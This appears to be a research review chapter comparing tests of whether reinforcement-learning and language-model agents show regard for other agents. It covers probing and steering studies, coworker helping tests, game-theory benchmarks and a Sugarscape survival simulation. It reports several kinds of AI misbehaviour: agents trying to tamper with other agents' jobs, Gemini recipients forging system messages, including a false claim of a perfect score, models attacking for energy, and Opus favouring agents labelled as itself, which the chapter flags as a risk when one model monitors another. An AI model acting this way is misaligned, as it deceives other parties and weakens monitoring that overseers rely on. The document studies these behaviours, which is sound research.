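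A successful probe shows that information is present in an agent's internal activity, but the agent may not use it. To test for use, researchers change that activity and see whether the behaviour changes. Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They first trained probes on the network's activity to predict where the agent would move and where it would push each box. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. They then added the probes' vectors to the network's activity to make the agent take a longer route than usual. This worked in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for vectors from untrained probes. Making the agent push a box along a longer route worked in 56 to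 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for vectors from untrained probes.

Sokoban has only one agent, but *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a 2026 blog post, applies the method to two agents that have to pass through three corridors without colliding. Neither is told the other's goal. A probe for the partner's corridor started at chance, with an F1 score of 0.344 (the maximum is 1), and reached 0.903 by the fifth step. But adding the probe's vectors to the network did not change the agent's route, and only the vector for the right-hand corridor shifted its next move more than a random vector did.

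The post's explanation is that the probe found a direction that predicts the partner's corridor but that the policy doesn't use. This is possible, so a failed intervention doesn't prove the information is unused. But the probe result is also weaker than it looks, because the post reports no comparison with a probe on the raw grid, and by the fifth step the partner's position may reveal its corridor. The two agents also share one set of network weights, so each may be predicting its partner from its own behaviour. The post calls this a major confound.

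Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the raw input can change the conclusion. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), probes on language-model agents predicted almost perfectly whether an agent would ask a question or act, but for one model a classifier that saw only features of the prompt scored 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1. The paper bases its claims on interventions rather than on the probes' accuracy. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) finds that language models represent what a sender meant more reliably than they act on it.

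Successful interventions show, within limits, that a network uses the information they change. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found a direction in two language models' activity that separates messages about mutual benefit from messages about putting oneself first. Removing it made the models switch between cooperating and defecting more often in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so their play depended on it. When Jeon and colleagues corrected a driving policy's wrong prediction about another vehicle, the policy's own plan became safer. However, they read that plan from the network with a second probe, which is weaker evidence than a change in how the car drives.

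All these probes test for what another agent will do or means to say. A probe for concern would have to measure how much the neighbour stands to gain or lose. If researchers found such a signal, they could reverse it, so that the network treats an open door as bad for the neighbour, without changing the grid. An agent that opens doors out of concern should then leave the door shut, while one that opens them out of habit, or to widen its neighbour's options, should keep opening them.

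## Tests of helping and competing with language-model agents

The learning agents in the door games and Pac-Man start out knowing nothing, and any consideration they show comes from the rewards they train on. A language model's habits are formed before the test begins. Researchers describe a situation to it in text, give it some commands to use, and record what it does. The test doesn't reward or change the model, so researchers have no reward function to inspect or selfishness weight to set.

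A language model can read that another agent has eight items to buy and no money, whereas a gridworld agent has to work out from its neighbour's movements that an open door would help. The other agent is often a second language model, which can ask for money. A language model that helps leaves some of its own jobs unfinished or supplies unbought, instead of losing points.

Cassel and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They used Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic), GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), Grok 4.3 (xAI) and Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI). In each of seven settings, the agent under test, called the responder, deals with a recipient that it could help or protect. In some settings the two agents work towards the same goal, in others their tasks are unrelated, and in others they need the same scarce resource.

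Averaged over all settings, Opus showed apparent welfare regard 38 per cent of the time and the other models 27 to 32 per cent. All three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Opus. The ranking depends a good deal on what counts as regard.

### Giving up one's own work

Three "coworker" settings come closest to the assistive game. In each, the responder has just enough of a resource to finish its own work, the recipient has none, and a fairly small gift would let the recipient finish everything.

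| Setting | What the responder has to give up | What the recipient can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared job queue | One of its six 18-minute jobs | Run about six 3-minute jobs |
| Shared test runner | Capacity for one and a half of its six batches | Run all 12 of its batches |
| Purchasing | One of the six items on its list | Buy all eight items on its list |

The next table shows how each model behaved as the responder in these settings and three others, averaged over the five recipients. All figures are percentages.

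| Setting and measure | Opus | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job queue: share of its own jobs given up | 19 | 23 | 16 | 34 | 18 |
| Test runner: gives capacity | 36 | 95 | 86 | 88 | 98 |
| Purchasing: gives enough for the whole list | 26 | 3 | 8 | 19 | 4 |
| Monitor: steps in against abuse | 68 | 24 | 62 | 97 | 56 |
| Manager: comforts a subagent | 69 | 16 | 45 | 1 | 34 |
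| Peer: comforts or praises | 15 | 5 | 22 | 0 | 30 |
| Peer: offers to help | 3 | 3 | 29 | 0 | 12 |

The first row is on a different scale from the rest. Giving up one job in six is 17 per cent, and it frees about enough time for all of the recipient's work. A responder that gave up 50 per cent would look more generous, but most of the time it freed would be wasted.

The test-runner and purchasing-desk settings pose almost the same problem, yet responders gave in in 81 per cent of sessions with the first and 12 per cent with the second. Kimi's rate fell from 98 per cent to 4 per cent. The wording of the instructions may explain the difference. The test-runner instructions tell the responder to do what the situation calls for, while the purchasing instructions tell it to complete its assigned purchases "end to end" and note that money sent to the other desk will not be available for its own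 list. GPT repeatedly refused on the grounds that a transfer would stop it from completing its required list.

In the door game, the helper loses its own points, but when a language model gives away its purchasing budget, the loss falls on whoever assigned the purchases. A refusal may reflect loyalty to that person, so it is weak evidence of how much the model cares for the other agent. A further test with Opus on the test runner supports this reading. Opus nearly always gave when the instructions made it a steward deciding how to allocate capacity among all the agents, but almost never did when they made it responsible for one service's backlog.

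Asking also mattered, unlike in the gridworld test, where the independent agent behind the door cannot ask. Grok recipients asked for a share of the job queue in 23 per cent of sessions, compared with 86 to 100 per cent for the other models. Responders gave up 10 per cent of their jobs for Grok and 21 to 28 per cent for the others.

### Comfort from a manager and from a peer

In the manager setting, the responder supervises a subagent that is fixing a software bug. A scripted review bot adds contemptuous remarks to its feedback, and the subagent has instructions to tell the responder how such treatment affects it. Consoling the subagent takes one message. In the peer setting, the responder has its own coding task and a deadline, and it can read a forum on which an unrelated agent reports that it keeps failing at a difficult proof.

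Opus, Gemini and GPT together comforted the subagent in 43 per cent of sessions but supported the peer in only 14 per cent. Cassel and colleagues suggest that a manager may feel some responsibility that a peer does not. A simpler difference is that the subagent reports directly to its manager, while the peer's posts are easy to ignore. Opus addressed the peer in only 32 per cent of sessions, and Grok in 2 per cent. Grok spent much of its time posting that it was idle, which the researchers treat as a failure to engage, not a decision to withhold comfort.

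Comforting the subagent can also serve the manager's own goals. In 91 per cent of the sessions where managers consoled the subagent, they also told it to ignore the remarks, which helps to keep it working. Managers filed a complaint about the reviewer in only 4 per cent of sessions, although those that did still got their software merged.

Across models, offering comfort did not go together with making sacrifices. Grok almost never consoled anyone but gave up the largest share of its jobs. In the job queue, test runner, purchasing and monitor settings, the researchers could determine the outcome almost entirely from logs, without a judge to interpret messages. Grok had the highest simple average across those four settings, at 59 per cent, while Opus was fourth at 37, just ahead of GPT at 36. Opus ranks first overall because of what it said to subagents and the protections it built into experiments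 on other models.

Those protections come from the researcher setting, in which a user asks the responder to write code for an experiment that might distress another model, such as a task rigged to fail. Opus took some protective action in 56 per cent of these builds, for instance by giving that model a way to quit. The user's stated reason mattered a lot. For one experiment, Opus added protections in 51 per cent of builds when the user gave no reason and in 98 per cent when the user mentioned AI welfare.

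### Cost, distress and the name on the label

Cassel and colleagues ran further tests on Opus, changing one factor at a time. Opus acted as a monitor, reading a conversation in which one agent insulted another, and could step in or let the conversation continue. The instructions stated how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in.

| Conversations left unreviewed | Opus steps in |
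|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 30 | 48% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 200 | 18% |

This resembles raising the penalty on the door button until an agent stops pressing it, except that the harm from stepping in may fall on other agents rather than on Opus. Those agents may be suffering abuse in the unreviewed conversations, so a monitor that cared about all of them equally would also step in less often as the number of unreviewed conversations rose. The curve therefore shows a trade-off between one agent and many, and cannot measure how Opus weighs another's welfare against its own. It also comes from three of the six conversations the researchers tried. In the other three, Opus stepped in at least 80 per cent of the time for every number of unreviewed conversations tested.

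In the distress test, Opus had just enough time to finish its own task when it saw a message from an agent working on a proof. Opus replied to 1 per cent or fewer of the messages at the three lowest levels of distress, to 95 per cent at the fourth and to all of them at the fifth. The researchers present this as sensitivity to distress, but the messages also differ in how much help the writer seems to need. At the third level, the agent says that the proof isn't "clicking" and that it is regrouping. At the fourth, it has been stuck for hours and doubts that it can finish. A separate model rated those two messages equally distressed, 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, so Opus may have been responding to practical need. Testing a message from an agent that was badly stuck but cheerful would help to separate the effect of need from that of distress.

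The test of labels is better controlled. In the purchasing setting, the researchers varied both the recipient's actual model and the name Opus saw. The recipient always needed $1,987 to buy everything on its list.

| Recipient's actual model | Shown as Opus 4.8 | Shown as GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 26% |

Opus gave GPT the money 51 per cent of the time when GPT was labelled as Opus, and gave another Opus the money 15 per cent of the time when that Opus was labelled as GPT. Across both recipient models, those labelled as Opus received the money 55 per cent of the time and those labelled as GPT 21 per cent. The recipient's actual model made almost no difference, with Opus receiving the money 37 per cent of the time and GPT 39 per cent.

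The money would buy the same things in every condition, so Opus cannot have been responding to a difference in what the recipient stood to gain. It may give more weight to the welfare of an agent it takes for a copy of itself, trust such an agent more, or think that they share a goal. In one later session, according to its reasoning summary, Opus reasoned that copies of itself were running both desks and so there was "no real competition" between them.

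In the monitor setting, Opus at first stepped in much more often for an agent with its own name, but the difference nearly vanished when the researchers repeated the test. Across all five models, they found no general tendency to favour a recipient of the same model in any of the three coworker settings.

This kind of favouritism matters for safety because developers sometimes use one model to check another, and a model that favours the one it checks may overlook misconduct. Regard for other agents could also make groups of agents easier to coordinate and less prone to conflict. Cassel and colleagues did not test whether the regard they measured leads to collusion.

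### Choosing the best joint outcome

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios about AI risks, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or race ahead while a rival faces the same choice. The same model chose for each side without seeing the other side's choice. The researchers counted how often its two choices led to the outcome with the highest combined payoff.

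| Game | What makes it difficult | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 47% | 2–98% |
| Chicken | Each side wants the other to give way, but a clash is worst for both | 77% | 36–92% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 47% | 23–68% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperation is best for both but risky alone | 57% | 20–85% |
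| Coordination | Both only need to match | 80% | 50–92% |
| No Conflict | Nothing | 100% | 96–100% |

The average, weighted by the number of scenarios, is 61 per cent. Not all of the remaining 39 per cent should count as selfishness. A player can do well in the Coordination game without caring about the other side if it guesses correctly what that side will choose, and models scored about 10 points lower when the researchers shuffled the order of the options. Of the six games, the Prisoner's Dilemma best tests concern for the other side, because a player that considers only its own payoff has a reason to defect every time. The models also differ most in this game, with Claude Opus 4.5 cooperating in 98 per cent of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent.

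Even in these scenarios, a model may cooperate for reasons other than the other agent's welfare. The scenarios involve dangers to third parties, so a model may limit weapons to protect civilians rather than to help the rival ministry. The model also speaks for a person in the story and has nothing of its own at stake.

Both players' payoffs lie between −10 and 10, but in the main test the models read only the story. When Cobben and colleagues added the payoffs to the story, the rate of best joint outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. With the payoffs alone, models chose the selfish option in 91 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Unlike a gridworld agent, which responds only to the numbers, a language model seems to take a payoff table as a cue to play a certain kind of game, so making the other player's gains explicit can make the model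 less considerate of them.

Telling a model what the other side will do can also make outcomes worse. The researchers tested six models with several additions to the scenarios. A neutral mediator who recommended a choice to each side worked best, raising the rate of best joint outcomes by 31 points. But in Chicken, binding contracts raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6 to 38 per cent, and an exchange of messages raised it to 26 per cent. Models that learned that the other side would give way often took advantage by driving straight on, and when both did this, they crashed.

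### Estimating another's payoffs by copying one's own

In the scenarios, a model can read what each side wants. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that lack this information. The agents run on Google's Gemini Pro, and each knows its own payoff formula but not anyone else's. In their written reasoning, they assume that the other agent's formula is the same as their own, which the researchers call "heuristic mirroring". This is similar to the golden-rule approach of Empathic DQN and to EMOTE's use of the learning agent's own values as a reference.

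One of their games has two firms that each choose a quantity to produce. The payoff to firm 1 is

π₁ = b₁x₁ − x₁(x₁ + x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two quantities and b₁ is how much firm 1 values each unit. With b at 15 for both, two selfish firms settle on 5 units and earn 25 points each. If both cut back to 3.75, they earn about 28.1 each. In a run that the researchers describe in detail, one agent cut its output to 4 in the second round. This lowered its own payoff to 24 and raised the other's to 30. The other agent soon followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75.

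Yao and colleagues describe this behaviour with a formula in which each agent adds θ times the other's estimated payoff to its own, and subtracts a penalty, with weight γ, for producing a different quantity from the other. If firm 1 maximises this sum, then

15 − 2x₁ − x₂ − θx₂ − γ(x₁ − x₂) = 0.

For the first cut, with x₁ = 4, x₂ = 5 and γ = 0, θ is 0.4. When both produce 3.75, θ is 1, which means the agent acts as though the other's points were worth as much as its own.

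The fit is ambiguous, as in all these tests, because one observed quantity cannot determine two weights. When the researchers made the other firm raise its output to 5.625, the first agent answered with 5. They conclude that θ had dropped to 0 and γ had risen to 1, meaning that the agent had switched from concern to punishment. But θ = 0.5 with γ = 5.5 fits that move equally well.

These fits also don't test whether the agent assumes the other firm's payoffs are like its own. The other firm's valuation, b₂, does not appear in the equation, because an extra unit from firm 1 lowers firm 2's payoff by exactly x₂ points whatever firm 2's valuation is. The evidence for mirroring is the agents' written reasoning, which may not match what drives their choices. However, cooperation broke down abruptly when the researchers gave the two firms very different valuations, as one might expect if each agent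 had been assuming that the other was like itself.

Much of the cooperation was probably strategic. The agents became more selfish as the game neared its end, and in the final round one made its most profitable move. An agent that valued the other's points for their own sake would have had no reason to stop cooperating then. In the other game, where agents bid for a shared resource, the researchers explained in the prompt that everyone gains when all bids fall, and told the agents to bid low and to punish anyone who exploited them.

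### Sharing or attacking when energy runs out

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models on a grid much like the ones in earlier sections, in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model of simple agents competing for food. Each agent has some energy, loses 2 units when it moves and 1 when it stays still, and dies at zero. It can give energy to a nearby agent, or attack, which kills the other agent and takes its energy. The prompt describes these rules but doesn't tell the agent to survive.

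In the harshest test, two agents stand side by side with 20 units each and no food. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model attacked or shared, first with the ordinary prompt and then with a prompt that called the situation a game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
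| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each is based on six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and one of six with the other. If the prompt made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 8 per cent of the time.

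Masumori and Ikegami write that the Claude models consistently put the other agent first. The table supports this for Haiku, but Sonnet shared in what seems to be a single trial. Their claim that aggression emerges in the larger models is also doubtful, because GPT-4.1 never attacked and, with the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Pro.

Sharing here also differs from opening a door in the door game, where a small sacrifice brings the neighbour a much larger gain. Two agents that stand still with 20 units of energy each will live for 20 more steps, or 40 between them. If one gives the other 10 units, the total is still 40. If one kills the other and takes all its energy, it lives for 40 steps alone. No choice increases the total, so an agent that cared equally about itself and the other and counted only steps survived would have no reason to prefer sharing to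 doing nothing.

### How closely these tests match the gridworld games

Most of the gridworld features have some counterpart in the tests with language models, though no single test has them all.

| Gridworld games | Language-model tests |
|---|---|
| Opening the door | Giving up jobs, capacity or money |
| The step and button penalties | The responder's own unfinished work |
| The independent agent's pellets | The recipient's jobs, batches or items |
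| Harming the other agent for points | Attacking for energy, defecting for a higher payoff |
| A fixed, silent independent agent | Usually a live model that can ask, argue or deceive |
| The selfish baseline | No direct counterpart |

The lack of a baseline limits what the results can show, because nobody can repeat a language model's whole training while leaving out regard for others. Researchers can only compare different models, or different versions of a situation, as Cassel and colleagues did with the labels.

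The tests also lack a common value range. The ranges in the Gridworlds and Pac-Man can be compared because both are in points that the agent trains on. A cancelled job, a box of first-aid supplies and 30 unreviewed conversations have no such common unit. The exchange rates in the coworker settings, such as one item for eight, only count things, and a responder might reasonably think that its one item matters more than the recipient's eight. Some responders kept their money because they believed that they would lose the first-aid supplies by giving, though they could have dropped the desk chairs instead. Energy in Sugarscape comes closest to a shared unit, since both agents burn it at the same rate and die without it. GT-HARMBENCH gives both players the same range, but only because its payoffs are written that way, and the models never see the payoffs in the main test.

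None of these four studies tests a model on a matched pair of tasks, one in which it can help by giving up a little and one in which it can gain by doing harm. Sugarscape comes closest, because the same agent can share or attack at the same moment. Haiku shared and did not attack, while GPT-4.1 did neither, so the researchers could not have predicted from GPT-4.1's restraint whether it would help. But it is hard to separate generosity from fear or confusion when both options are part of a single choice and the two agents are equally close to death and able to kill each other.

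In the shared job queue, the same model could behave quite differently depending on its role in the bargain. As responders, some models gave up their own jobs for the other agent. Agents also made 153 attempts to cancel, delay or alter the other agent's jobs, all of which the system blocked. Every model tried to tamper more often as the recipient, when it had nothing, than as the responder. Gemini recipients sent ten forged system messages to get the other agent to cancel its work, including one claiming that the simulation had ended with a perfect score.

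This comparison is not matched either, because the recipient was desperate and the responder was comfortable. The purchasing-desk test could provide a better one if a second version let the responder take $1,987 from the other desk and gain an item, instead of sending $1,987 and losing an item, as it can now. The sums, lists and instructions would stay the same.
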